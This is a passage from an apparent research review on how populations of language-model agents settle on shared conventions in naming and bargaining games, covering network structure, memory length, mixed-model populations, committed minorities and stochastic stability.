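Bin Tareaf also tried a version that rewarded agents for choosing different names, and reports that this did not reverse the formation of conventions. If agents keep matching when doing so loses them points, their shared name isn't self-enforcing.

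A shared prior explains less of the results from Flint Ashery and colleagues. They shuffled the letters from the start, and their agents seldom matched in the first interactions. Bin Tareaf's models were also small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so larger models may behave differently.

### No agent gains more from one name than another

The main limit of this evidence about fairness is that the agents have nothing to divide, so none has a reason to resist the name that is spreading. A slight habit of breaking ties in favour of M can therefore be enough to decide the outcome. In a game of division, agents that move from 50–50 to the smaller side of 70–30 get 20 fewer units every time they play. It is an open question whether a similar habit would still decide the outcome if it left one side worse off.

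The populations above also consist of copies of a single model, and any agent can meet any other. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that the stronger model's name takes over in populations that mix models. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) studies agents that meet only three neighbours. The agents in both studies have no conflicting interests over the name.

The contract game would add that conflict with only a small change to the experiment, because it is essentially a naming game in which each name stands for a division. Matching on M could pay buyers 70 and sellers 30, while matching on Q paid the reverse. Researchers could extract separate probability tables for buyers and sellers and simulate large populations as before. They could then swap the meanings of M and Q to test whether a population that had settled on M was following a preference for the letter,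 in which case it would keep choosing M, or following the division, in which case it would switch to Q.

If all the language models in a population asked for 50 in the first round, their agreement would come from shared priors, because they would not yet have learned anything from each other. Starting them with a history of 70–30 splits would test whether they could also learn a convention.

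## Memory, networks and the speed of settling

Most of the populations described so far were well mixed, but software agents often deal with a few regular partners. This can change how quickly a population settles on its first convention and how long errors take to move it to another. A network that shortens one of these times may lengthen the other.

### How one error can spread

In the calculation for two groups at 70–30, change took so long that the first convention would in practice be permanent. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, found that history has this lasting influence in large populations where anyone may meet anyone. Agents who deal with only a few neighbours can change convention much sooner.

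Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, works through the argument for agents on a ring. In one of his games, two agents get 3 each if both choose A and 4 each if both choose B. If they differ, the one that chose A gets 2 and the other gets 0. Everyone would be better off if all chose B, but A is safer and is the best reply when more than 40% of an agent's partners choose it.

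Suppose 101 agents all choose B. If the population is well mixed, 40 of them must choose A by mistake before the rest have reason to switch. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of this in any one period is about one in 10⁵², and a larger population would need more errors.

On a ring, each agent deals only with the two next to it. If one agent chooses A by mistake, half of each neighbour's partners choose A, which is more than 40%. A neighbour that revises its choice before the first agent corrects its mistake therefore switches to A too. Each of the two then has a partner choosing A, so both keep choosing it, and the agents on either side of them switch in turn.

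Errors start stretches of A in many places, and these merge, so A doesn't have to spread all the way round the ring from one starting point. If each agent revises about once a period and errs 1% of the time, a rough calculation puts A at three-quarters of the ring after 15 periods and over 90% after 20. The size of the ring hardly affects these times, since a ring ten times as long has ten times as many places where A can start.

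Moving back to B is much harder. An agent that chooses B by mistake inside a stretch of A leaves each neighbour with one partner at A, which is enough to keep that neighbour at A. At least 50 of the 101 agents must choose B by mistake to undo A completely. A is therefore stochastically stable on the ring, as it is in the well-mixed population, but the ring settles on A within a few dozen periods.

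The number of neighbours still matters. If each agent deals with *k* others on each side, *k* adjacent errors are enough to start the spread, and the waiting time grows like 1/ε^*k* as the error rate ε falls. The waiting time does not depend on population size, but it could be very long even with ten neighbours each (*k* = 5) and an error rate of 1%.

Local contact also weakens Bergin and Lipman's objection that suitable error rates can make any strict equilibrium stable. Suppose agents at B err with probability ε² instead of ε, so each of their errors counts twice toward the resistance. In the well-mixed population, the resistance is then 80 for moving to A and 60 for leaving it, so B becomes stable. On the ring, the resistance is 2 for moving to A and at least 50 for leaving it, so A remains stable. Weidenholzer credits this argument to Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi.

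In this game all agents have the same interests. A conflict of interest can stop a convention from spreading, as in the earlier example where one contract paid 50 to each side and the other paid 70 to the rich and 30 to the poor. Suppose rich and poor agents alternate around a ring, and an agent's two neighbours follow different contracts. A poor agent in that position expects 25 from the equal contract and 15 from the unequal one, while a rich agent expects 25 and 35. Each therefore keeps to the contract it prefers, and a border between a poor agent on the equal side and a rich agent on the unequal side stays where it is until someone errs. Under uniform errors, the border is equally likely to move either way. Ellison's fast change depends on one convention spreading at the borders, which a convention about division may not do.

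### Fast change without neighbours

Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, show that a well-mixed population can also change quickly if errors are common enough. Their agents choose between an old convention that pays 1 and a new one that pays 1 + α, and earn nothing if they fail to match. Errors are logit, so when a fraction *x* of the population follows the new convention, an agent that revises its choice picks it with probability

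*f*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(β[1 − (2 + α)*x*])).

In a large population, *x* rises as long as *f*(*x*) is greater than *x*. When everyone follows the old convention, *f*(0) is the error rate. The first errors make the new convention slightly more attractive, so more agents choose it. If errors are rare, this growth soon stops at a point where *f*(*x*) = *x*. To get past that point, many agents must err at about the same time, and the wait for this grows exponentially with the population. If errors are more common, growth continues until most agents have switched, and the time this takes has an upper bound that doesn't depend on population size.

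Kreindler and Young prove that with an initial error rate above about 12% (β below 2), any advantage is enough for fast change. At lower error rates, the advantage must be large enough that the early stopping point disappears.

| Initial error rate | How much better the new convention must be |
|---|---|
| 12% | Any amount |
| 10% | 5% |
| 5% | 74% |
| 1% | 615% |

If the new convention is worth twice as much as the old one and the error rate is 5%, the equation predicts 90% adoption after about 15 revisions per agent. At error rates of about 5%, Kreindler and Young find waits of 20 to 50 revisions per agent, similar to Ellison's results for local contact.

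But the same errors also keep some agents from following the new convention. With an error rate of 12% and an advantage of 10%, adoption levels off at about 79%. Young (2010), in *The Dynamics of Social Innovation*, finds the same trade-off on networks. Agents can't stay coordinated if errors are too frequent, but a new convention takes exponentially long to get established if they are too rare, so change is fast only at intermediate error rates. Small groups whose members interact mainly with one another make fast change easier, because a new convention can survive in one group before the others adopt it.

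A short memory can have some of the same effects as errors. Kreindler and Young describe a result by Sandholm about agents that respond to small random samples. In Weidenholzer's game, an agent that looks at two others chooses A if either of them did. If 10% of the population chooses A, a sample of two contains at least one A 19% of the time, so A spreads even if nobody errs. An agent that looked at 100 others would almost always keep choosing B.

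### Sixteen agents with short and long memories

*Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* varied both the agents' memory and the network connecting them. Sixteen copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash played the naming game with ten letters. Each agent met only three fixed neighbours and remembered its last two, five or ten interactions. The researchers ran each combination of eight networks and three memory lengths 18 times, for a total of 432 runs. Each run lasted 1,600 rounds. A round was a single meeting between two agents, so each agent played about once every eight rounds.

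The four networks that the researchers call decentralised have short paths between agents and little clustering. The four they call centralised consist largely of tight clusters with few links between them. The table shows the average settling time and the share of meetings with matching letters in the last 50 rounds.

| Network | Memory | Settling time (rounds) | Final match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
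| Decentralised | 2 | 419 | 99.6% |
| Decentralised | 5 | 482 | 91.5% |
| Decentralised | 10 | 615 | 85.2% |
| Centralised | 2 | 926 | 94.2% |
| Centralised | 5 | 284 | 90.6% |
| Centralised | 10 | 190 | 89.1% |

Longer memory slowed settling in decentralised networks and sped it up in centralised ones. But a run counted as settled once the number of letters used stayed within half a letter of its final average, even if several letters were still in use. The centralised networks with long memories settled quickly because their clusters soon fixed on different letters.

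Longer memory makes the borders between clusters more stable. Suppose an agent at the edge of a cluster has two neighbours in its own cluster and one outside it who uses a different letter, so a third of its meetings are with the outsider. If the agent remembers two meetings, there is a 56% chance that the cluster's letter does not make up a majority of its memory. The agent therefore often has reason to change letters, and the border keeps moving. If it remembers ten meetings, the chance falls to 21%, and the border holds.

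In decentralised networks, most agents are exposed to competing letters, and few clusters are isolated enough for one letter to become established. Agents with short memories soon drop a letter that stops working. Those with long memories keep responding to partners' old choices, so the population settles more slowly and less completely.

The match rate can also be high when the population is split. Sixteen agents with three neighbours each have 24 links. If two clusters use different letters and only two links join them, the other 22 links still produce matches, a rate of 92%. Longer memory left more letters in use in both kinds of network, and centralised networks kept more letters than decentralised ones at every memory length. The median run was down to three letters or fewer within about 200 rounds, but only a minority of runs had a single letter by then.

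A split mainly hurts the agents that link the groups. In all eight networks, agents on more of the shortest paths between others matched less often. An agent that fails to match one of its three neighbours earns an average of 50 points per meeting, while an agent that matches all three earns 100. Agents can therefore end up with unequal earnings even when the game gives them nothing to divide.

Longer memory slows settling in decentralised networks and speeds it up in centralised ones when the definition of settling uses any allowance between a quarter of a letter and one and a half letters, although the size of the gaps changes. With an allowance of one letter, decentralised networks settle in 303 rounds at memory two and 322 at memory ten, while centralised networks take 424 and 70.

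### Which rule the agents follow

The researchers then compared the agents' choices with two simple rules. Under fictitious play, an agent values each letter *i* by how often its partners have chosen it:

*U*(*i*) = 100*b*(*i*) − 50[1 − *b*(*i*)],

where *b*(*i*) is that letter's share of the partner choices in memory. Under reward learning, a letter's value is the average payoff the agent has earned from choosing it. For both rules, the probability of a letter was proportional to e^(*U*(*i*)/τ), as with logit errors, and the researchers estimated τ separately for each run.

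If an agent has chosen P twice and both partners chose M, fictitious play values M at 100 and every other letter at −50. Reward learning values P at −50 and every untried letter at 0, so M ranks no higher than the other eight untried letters. Fictitious play fitted the choices better at all three memory lengths, and its advantage was largest at length two. Once neighbours agree, the two rules predict nearly the same choices.

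Agents that respond to their partners' recent choices, with logit noise, behave close to how adaptive play assumes. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (Saab and Abdallah, 2026) provides further support. In the settings tested, removing partners' choices from the agents' histories eliminated agreement, while shuffling the order of each agent's records left it largely intact.

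Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini picked the same letter as Gemini in 95.4% and 94.2% of cases when given 240 histories from the Gemini experiment. The histories came from rounds 100 to 200, when many populations still used several letters.

A model's good fit to ordinary choices is weak evidence that it estimates the rare errors that determine waiting times correctly. Suppose an agent remembers only matches on M, so that M's value is 150 points above that of any other letter. If τ is 20, the chance of choosing a particular other letter is about one in 1,800. If τ is 10, it is about one in 3.3 million. Either value would correctly predict nearly all of the agent's choices in a settled population. But if leaving the convention took five such errors, the probabilities of leaving estimated from the two values would differ by a factor of about 10¹⁶.

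The naming game also cannot show whether errors become less likely as the payoff loss grows, as the logit rule assumes. At a settled convention, every wrong letter lowers the expected payoff by the same 150 points, so uniform and logit errors follow the same pattern. A demand game would distinguish them because its errors lead to different payoff losses.

Fictitious play also ignores the order of the records, but some models are very sensitive to it. Saab and Abdallah gave two Qwen2.5 models, 14B and 32B, three records in which two partners had used one label and the third had used another. A best reply to all the records would always follow the majority. When the minority record came last, the 14B model ranked the minority label first in 91.6% of cases and the 32B model did so in 25.0%. With four records against one, the figures were 68.6% and 2.7%.

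### Reaching agreement and keeping it

This difference in how the models respond to recent records may help explain which populations keep a convention. Saab and Abdallah mostly studied groups of ten agents that chose among ten made-up labels for 200 rounds. In the well-mixed version, none of the 45 groups without a history ended in agreement. With a memory of three or ten, every group agreed at some point, but not all stayed in agreement.

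| Model | Ended in agreement, memory 3 | Ended in agreement, memory 10 |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

Longer memory appears to have hurt only the 14B model, so the steady decline in agreement as memory grew in the Gemini experiment may not apply to every model.

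Saab and Abdallah compared the 14B and 32B models in 72 matched pairs of runs that used several ways of choosing partners. Every group reached agreement at some point. All 72 of the 14B groups later lost it, and none was in agreement throughout the last 20 rounds. Only three of the 32B groups ever lost agreement, and all 72 ended in lasting agreement. When they first agreed, the 14B agents gave the leading label an average probability of 98.6%, compared with 97.8% for the 32B agents, so they were no less certain at that point.

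To test the effect of record order, the researchers inserted a conflicting record into the histories of groups that had already agreed. When it was the newest record, it broke the agreement in all 18 runs for each model. When it was the oldest, it broke the agreement in 10 of 18 runs with the 14B model and in none with the 32B model. All the groups recovered, so the conflicting record disrupted agreement temporarily but didn't change the convention, and sensitivity to order can't fully explain why the 14B groups kept leaving agreement.

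Even so, the result is another reason to doubt that errors are independent, because one agent's odd choice can make its next partner more likely to make one too.

Agreement also depended on how Saab and Abdallah chose the pairs. One method allowed two agents to meet only if their probabilities for the ten labels had been similar in the previous round. With this method, none of 126 groups of 32B agents with memory reached full agreement, although every agent had a partner in every round. All comparable groups reached full agreement with the other methods.

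In a population that combined four models, pairing agents by similarity hindered agreement because similar agents met one another too often and some agents hardly met anyone. Of 126 runs with memory, 21 ended in agreement under this pairing. The number rose to 31 when the researchers kept the same agents active in each round but paired them at random, and to 78 when they kept only the number of pairs and drew the agents at random too.

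### Networks of up to 100,000 agents

The simulations in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* used the tables of choice probabilities described earlier, with two words and a memory of five. For GPT-4o, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, well-mixed populations generally agreed fastest, and those where each agent had four fixed random neighbours agreed slowest. With 10,000 QwQ-32B agents, agreement was 1.3 to 12.2 times slower with four neighbours than in a well-mixed population, depending on the words. With 16 neighbours it was at most 1.8 times slower, and with 256 the difference was no more than 5%.

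This is consistent with Ellison, whose agents start at an established convention, where local contact helps a better-placed alternative start to spread. The agents here start with empty memories, and local contact lets neighbours agree on a word that much of the population will later reject. Reshuffling partners before every meeting, while keeping each agent's number of links the same, typically brought agreement 14% sooner, and 45% sooner in the ten slowest cases.

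Llama 3.1 provides a closer parallel to Ellison's result. Smaller well-mixed populations do agree on one word from each of the two pairs that left large ones in a lasting mixture, but only after chance breaks the deadlock. The table shows the average number of rounds until agreement, where a round contains as many meetings as there are agents.

| Words | Agents | Well mixed | Four neighbours each |
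|---|---|---|---|
| "young" and "old" | 100 | 187 | 38 |
| "young" and "old" | 200 | 2,160 | 51 |
| "more" and "less" | 100 | 955 | 42 |
| "more" and "less" | 200 | 188,700 | 87 |

Doubling the well-mixed population multiplied the time to agreement by 12 for the first pair and by almost 200 for the second, but had much less effect on the networks. With "young" and "old", the median time on the networks rose only from 64 to 79 rounds as the population grew from 1,000 to 100,000, while well-mixed populations of these sizes never agreed. Agents had to keep the same neighbours, because no population agreed when the researchers kept reshuffling partners. With "more" and "less", however, only a tenth of the networks of 1,000 agents agreed, and none of the larger ones did.

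Apart from these two pairs, every combination of model and words ended in agreement on every network, while the groups of 16 Gemini agents often stayed split. Several differences could explain this. The large populations had two words instead of ten, their networks had no tight clusters, and most of the models leaned towards one word, which helps that word spread.

The network occasionally changed which word won. GPT-4o populations of 10,000 always settled on "she" over "he" when well mixed, but 95% of them settled on "he" when each agent had four neighbours. The same word won on every network in 40 of the 42 combinations, but the exceptions show that a well-mixed test does not always predict which convention a network will adopt.

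### Where a committed minority sits

The same simulations measured how large a committed minority must be to overturn an established convention. The researchers started 10,000 agents with memories full of one word, had some of them always say the other word, and looked for the smallest minority that converted the population in at least half the runs.

The median minority needed to displace the word a population favoured was 16.6% for GPT-4o in well-mixed populations and 12.2% when each agent had four neighbours. For Phi-4, it fell from 28.8% to 12.8%. Both results fit the idea that local contact helps an alternative become established. The figure hardly changed for QwQ-32B (43.5% and 42.2%), and it rose from 23.7% to 30.7% for Llama 3.1. Llama's less favoured words were far easier to displace, and for six word pairs it took between 1 and 32 agents out of 10,000.

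Position mattered even more on networks where some agents had many more links than others. The table gives median minorities across all four models for two networks, one with very unequal numbers of links and one where most agents have four or five links.

| Position of the committed agents | Very unequal network | Nearly equal network |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random agents | 16.0% | 12.8% |
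| Least-connected agents | 34.9% | 15.4% |

Differences in how often agents meet seem to explain most of this. On the very unequal network, the best-connected 2.5% of agents have about 55 links each, compared with an average of 8.6. Because the simulation picks links at random, these agents fill about 16% of all places in meetings. The least-connected 35% have just over four links each and fill about 17%. At all three medians in that column, the minority therefore fills roughly a sixth of the places. On the nearly equal network, the same calculation gives about 13% for all three positions.

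A few purchasing agents that deal with thousands of sellers could therefore influence a market's convention far out of proportion to their number. The size of this effect is uncertain for conventions about prices or shares, because sellers, unlike agents in the naming game, would be worse off if they followed the purchasing agents.

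## Different language models in one population

Most of the naming-game populations above consisted of copies of a single model, but a market would include agents built on different models. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi and colleagues put three models from the same family into one population, such as eight agents each of Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Each model had its own meaningless label, such as "fmhja", which filled all 20 places in its agents' memories at the start. In each interaction, one agent looked at its memory and named a label, and a second agent replaced the oldest entry in its own memory with that label. The prompt offered no reward and contained no instruction to agree.

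### The larger model's label usually wins

In all seven families, the population most often adopted the label of the largest or most capable model, followed by the medium one and then the small one. Each family had 108 runs. By chance, each of the three models would win a third of them, but Gemma 4's largest model won 78%. Agents of all three models first picked up one another's labels until their memories were mixed, and the population moved towards one label only after that, so the winning agents did not simply stick to their own label.

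The larger model also won most runs when the researchers mixed 12 agents of each model and cut the memory to six. GPT-5 beat GPT-5 mini in 67% of 48 runs, and Gemma 4 31B beat Gemma 4 E4B equally often. Opus 5 beat Haiku 4.5 in 81%, and the largest Qwen 3.5 model beat the medium one in 83%. A longer memory helped the larger model in the open-weight families, but it didn't help GPT-5. Qwen 2.5 32B beat the 14B version in 56% of runs with a memory of six and in 92% with a memory of 40.

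Three models of similar size from different families came much closer to a tie. Gemma 4 31B won 39% of runs, Qwen 2.5 32B won 36% and Qwen 3.5 27B won 25%. Qwen 2.5 won almost as often as Gemma 4, although it scores 69% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 85% for Gemma 4. Test scores may therefore be poor predictors of influence across families, even though they match the order of influence within each family.

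The number of interactions needed to reach consensus grew roughly as *N*^1.3 to *N*^1.4, where *N* is the number of agents, and as *H*^0.6 to *H*^0.9, where *H* is memory length. If a round contains as many interactions as there are agents, doubling the population adds 23% to 32% to the number of rounds, and doubling the memory adds 52% to 87%. For the classical naming game, whose agents follow a fixed rule, *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) gives *N*^1.5, so doubling the population adds 41%.

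In populations that used a single model, the favoured word won more reliably as the population grew, but mixed populations show no such steady trend. With a memory of 20, the largest Gemma 4 model won 69%, 50%, 53% and 83% of runs in populations of 3, 6, 12 and 24. Each figure comes from only 36 runs, so some of the variation is due to chance.

### An energy with one well for each label

Minegishi and colleagues explain these results by starting with how one agent responds to its memory. If label *k* fills a share *m*ₖ of the memory, the agent names it with probability

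*m*ₖ[1 + *w*(*m*ₖ − Σ *m*ₗ²)],

where the sum runs over all the labels and *w* is the model's assertion strength. An agent with *w* = 0 names each label exactly as often as it appears in memory. A higher *w* makes the agent name the most common label more often than that. If one of two labels fills 60% of the memory, the agent names it 60% of the time when *w* is 0, 72% when *w* is 2.52 and 77% when *w* is 3.44.

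The researchers estimated *w* from the agents' choices in the three open-weight families.

| Family | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 3.44 | 3.19 | 2.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.91 | 1.55 | 0.22 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.01 | 1.92 | 0.80 |

The stronger model pulls the others toward its label because it names the majority label in its memory more often than they do. Suppose a population is half Gemma 4 31B and half E4B, and 60% of each agent's memory is its own model's label, so the two labels are equally common in memory overall. The 31B agents name their own label 77% of the time, while the E4B agents name theirs 72% of the time and the 31B label the other 28%. The 31B label therefore makes up about 52% of all the labels named, and its share of the agents' memories grows slightly after each round. Eventually it becomes the majority label in the E4B agents' memories too, and they then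 name it more often than it appears there.

This resembles the advantage that agents with larger samples have in Young's bargaining model. Near an even split, a model with a strength of 3.44 responds much like an agent that draws 11 entries from its memory and follows the majority, and a model with a strength of 2.52 responds much like an agent that draws seven.

For the whole population, let *X*ₖ be the share of choices that go to label *k*, and let *w*ₖ be the strength of the model that started with that label. Minegishi and colleagues define an energy

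*E* = −½ Σ *w*ₖ*X*ₖ²

and assume that the population moves downhill. Raising *X*ₖ lowers the energy at the rate *w*ₖ*X*ₖ, which acts as a push towards label *k*. The shares must still add up to one, so a label gains only if its push exceeds the average push. A label that nobody names can't spread, so its growth is also proportional to its current share. Together these conditions give

d*X*ₖ/dτ = *X*ₖ(*w*ₖ*X*ₖ − Σ *w*ₗ*X*ₗ²),

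where one unit of τ is the time it takes to replace a whole memory, about 20 rounds here. This is a replicator equation, the standard equation in evolutionary game theory for types that spread when they do better than average.

When every agent names label *k*, the energy is −*w*ₖ/2, so each label has an energy well, and the strongest model's label has the deepest one. For Gemma 4, the energies at the bottom of the wells are −1.72 for 31B, −1.59 for the medium model and −1.26 for E4B. When the three labels are equally common, each label's growth rate is one ninth of the amount by which its model's strength exceeds the average. The 31B label grows at 0.043 and the medium model's at 0.016, while E4B's shrinks at 0.059.

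The equation also implies that a weaker label can win if enough agents start with it. With two labels, the one with the larger product of strength and share grows. The 31B label should beat E4B's whenever it starts with more than 2.52/(3.44 + 2.52), or 42%, of the population. Fourteen E4B agents should usually beat ten 31B agents, but the experiment used only groups of equal size.

The account fits the data moderately well. For Gemma 4, the correlation between the predicted and measured changes in one round was 0.65. The order of the strengths matched the order of the win rates in all nine comparisons within the open-weight families. But the strengths come from the same runs they explain, so this match tests consistency rather than prediction. For the GPT, Claude and Gemini models, the same method couldn't distinguish the large model from the medium one, although the large one won more often.

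Minegishi and colleagues suggest that larger models have higher strengths because they are better at in-context learning (picking up patterns from the prompt), but they did not test this directly.

### Influence over the first convention

The small models won 7% to 9% of the open-weight runs, and in those runs the energy often rose when it should have fallen. A 31B agent whose memory is full of E4B's label repeats that label as firmly as it once repeated its own, but in the equation a label always spreads with the strength of the model that introduced it. The researchers tried a version in which each agent's strength applies to whatever label it is naming. The energy then fell in most rounds of these runs too, but all the wells were equally deep, so the equation could no longer predict which label would win.

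Stochastic stability would predict equal wells. The labels are meaningless, so if the models treat them alike, swapping two labels changes only the starting memories. Once the population has agreed, it keeps no record of which model brought the winning label. If rare errors later moved the population from label to label, it would spend a third of its time at each in the long run. The larger model influences which convention the population reaches first, but has no lasting advantage in this game.

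A lasting advantage requires agents that respond to the two conventions differently. In *Building Stable Conventions*, Newton (2018) considers populations whose members follow different rules, such as best reply and imitation. Roughly, a rule favours convention A over B if an agent following it switches from B to A at least as readily as it would switch from A to B in the mirror-image situation, and if having more agents at A never makes that agent less likely to switch to A. Newton proves that if every agent's rule favours A, then A is stochastically stable, whatever the mixture of rules.

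The theorem doesn't cover a mixture whose members favour different conventions. Populations of QwQ-32B and of Phi-4 settled on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and of Llama 3.1 settled on "his". If they did so because their rules favour those words in Newton's sense, the theorem would predict "her" for a mixture of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 but make no prediction for a mixture of Phi-4 and GPT-4o.

Some mixed populations may never agree on one convention. *Adaptive dynamics in games played by heterogeneous populations* studies populations that mix agents that choose best replies with conformists, which copy the majority, and nonconformists, which do the opposite. These populations can cycle forever, even when nearly all agents choose best replies. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) shows that different attitudes to risk can split a population between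 two actions, even though all its members have the same payoffs and prefer the same joint outcome. Under some conditions, the split is stochastically stable. By contrast, the mixed populations of language models reached agreement in all but one of the 324 runs with open-weight models.

### Committed minorities

A committed agent is the extreme case of an agent that others can't influence. Flint Ashery and colleagues measured how many such agents it takes to overturn an established convention. They filled every agent's memory with the same letter, either Q or M, then had some agents always name the other letter. They counted a convention as overturned when 95% of recent interactions were matches again, within 30 rounds for most models. The populations had 24 agents, or 48 for Llama 3.

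| Model | Agents needed to overturn M | Agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

These populations tended to settle on M by themselves, and for every model M was at least as hard to overturn as Q. The zero for Llama 3.1 means that its population switched from Q to M without any committed agents. Overturning M among Llama 2 agents took a committed majority of two-thirds of the population. With fewer committed agents than the threshold, the populations settled into a mixture of both letters. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

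Bin Tareaf tested whether minorities of 10% to 40% could overturn conventions in populations of 24, with ten possible names. Among the nine models that formed conventions and were tested in this way, a minority of 20% was enough for two, 30% for another two and 40% for three. Even 40% failed to overturn the conventions of Gemma 2 and Mistral.

The threshold can differ greatly between the two directions of the same change, so a single figure for how easily a population changes its conventions would be misleading. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) calculated thresholds for large populations that choose among words for emotions. For one pair of words, a committed group of 3% was enough to move DeepSeek agents from one word to the other, but the reverse change took more than 63%. For another pair, the thresholds were closer, at 21% and 29%.

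The assertion strengths also imply a threshold. Suppose a share *p* of the agents always name the new label, and the old label fills a share *m* of the other agents' memories. The old label can hold its place if the others hear it as often as they remember it, which requires

(1 − *p*)[1 + *w*(1 − *m*)(2*m* − 1)] = 1.

The product (1 − *m*)(2*m* − 1) is at most 1/8, so no such balance exists once *p* exceeds *w*/(8 + *w*). This threshold is 24% for Gemma 4 E4B and 30% for the 31B model. The 31B figure falls to 29% if probabilities that the formula puts above 100% are capped at 100%.

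These calculated thresholds rise with a model's strength, but measured thresholds do not always do so. For Qwen 2.5 14B, the formula gives 19%, close to the 20% Bin Tareaf measured. For the 7B version it gives 9%, but Bin Tareaf found that overturning the convention took a minority of 40%. Bin Tareaf's agents had rewards, shorter memories and names that some of them already favoured, and any of these could make a convention harder to overturn. A model's strength estimated in one game may therefore not apply in another.

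### Thresholds are not resistances

In the simplest theory, the threshold and the resistance of a convention are nearly the same number. In Weidenholzer's game, where everyone meets everyone, A becomes the best reply once 40% of the others choose it, whether they are committed to A or chose it by mistake. If this held for language models, a convention that takes 63% to overturn would be stochastically stable against one that takes 3%. The first convention may well be stochastically stable, but the thresholds alone don't prove it.

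One reason is that committed agents keep repeating their choice, while an agent that makes an error usually goes back to its best reply. Suppose each agent follows the majority of the last five choices it has seen. In a large population, errors must raise a new label to half of all choices before it can spread without further errors. A committed minority of about 17% is enough to make it spread, because some agents will by chance see the new label three times in five and start to repeat it.

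The threshold for overturning a convention also doesn't measure how often agents err. Once Llama 3 populations had agreed on M, their agents stopped trying Q, yet six committed agents out of 48 could overturn the convention. Llama 3.1 agents still tried Q occasionally, but overturning M took ten committed agents out of 24. The Llama 3 convention could therefore last longer when no agents are committed to Q, even though a smaller share of committed agents can overturn it. Newton defines the resistance of a move by how fast its probability falls as errors become rarer, and no experiment with committed agents measures that.

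Accounting for the payoff an agent loses by making an error can even reverse the ranking. In the earlier game with four contracts, the convention that took the most errors to upset did not have the highest resistance under logit errors. Committed agents name their label however much payoff they lose, so an experiment that uses them can't detect this difference.

The fitted assertion strengths can't supply the missing error rates either. With two labels and a strength above 1, the formula gives the majority label a probability above 100% when a memory is nearly uniform. The formula describes how agents respond to mixed memories, but resistance depends on what they do when almost every entry is the same.

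### If one label paid more

The labels in these experiments did not differ in payoff, so any conclusion about how agents would divide a benefit is an inference. In the contract game suggested earlier, M gives buyers 70 and sellers 30, and Q gives the reverse. Suppose all the buyers run on one model and all the sellers on another. If both models only amplified the choices most common in their memories, the more influential model's opening choices would usually settle the division. But unequal payoffs give the side that would get 30 a reason to hold out, and a steadier model doesn't necessarily benefit.

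Suppose the agents choose best replies to samples of ten, and the sellers' model errs twice as often as the buyers' model. When M is established, three buyers naming Q by mistake are enough to make a seller switch to Q. When Q is established, three sellers naming M by mistake are enough to make a buyer switch to M. Three errors by sellers are 2³ = 8 times as likely as three by buyers, so the population leaves Q more often than it leaves M. It therefore spends most of its time at M, which favours the buyers, whose model errs less often.

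Directed errors reverse the advantage. Buyers now never name Q by mistake when M is established, so M breaks down only if sellers insist on Q. A buyer gives way when seven sellers in a sample of ten do so, and seven buyers must likewise insist on M to displace Q. Seven errors by sellers are 2⁷ = 128 times as likely as seven by buyers, so the population spends most of its time at Q, which favours the sellers. A company choosing a model to bargain for it would need to know the direction of the model's errors as well as their frequency.

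Another kind of responder could do better than either. *Games Between Responsive Behavioural Rules* (Khan, 2018) studies "extremely optimistic" agents, which sample past play and assume that their next partner will make whichever sampled choice is best for the agent. An optimistic seller will name Q as long as one buyer in its sample did, even if the other nine named M. One error is therefore enough to start a move to the sellers' preferred convention, but it takes many to leave it.

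Khan proves that the convention optimistic agents like best is always stochastically stable. In bargaining games, the other side ends up with the convention it likes least if its decision rule differs enough from optimism. Optimistic agents ignore which choice is most common in their memory, so a model with little influence over which names a population adopts could still do very well in a negotiation.

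Such an advantage may not last if agents can change their rules. In *Evolutionary stability of behavioural rules in bargaining*, Khan lets the rules compete and finds that the only neutrally stable state is one where everyone demands half. Neutral stability means that a few agents with a different rule can't do better than the rest. Swapping roles also leads to equal shares in Young's model. Agents would neither change rules nor swap roles in a market where one company's model always buys, another's always sells, and neither company replaces its model.

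## Adding agents with fixed fairness rules to a population of learners

Committed agents can overturn a shared name in a naming game, where nobody loses money by giving way. But an agent that insists on a fair division can lose money, and so can anyone who copies it. A model from February 2026 adds AI agents with fixed fairness rules to a population of people playing the ultimatum game, and calculates how often those people divide the money equally in the long run.

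The model has 100 people who always propose and 100 who always respond. Proposers offer either 0.5 or 0.1 of a total of 1. Strict responders refuse 0.1, and lenient ones accept both offers. AI proposers always offer 0.5, and AI responders are always strict.

People learn by imitation. Now and then, a person looks at another player in the same role, who may be an AI agent, and copies that player's strategy with probability

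1 / (1 + e^(−β*g*)),

where *g* is how much more the other player earns on average and β is the selection intensity. If the other player earns 0.4 less, the chance of copying is 49% at β = 0.1, 40% at β = 1 and almost zero at β = 100.

*Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (2023) uses the same kind of copying rule and notes that people who learn this way often end up offering nothing and accepting any offer. When every offer is fair, responders who would reject low offers earn no more than those who would accept them, so the more lenient responders can spread by chance and make low offers profitable.

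### When a low offer stops paying

A fair offer always earns the proposer 0.5. A low offer earns 0.9 from a lenient responder and nothing from a strict one, so it earns less on average than a fair offer once more than 4/9 (44%) of responders are strict.

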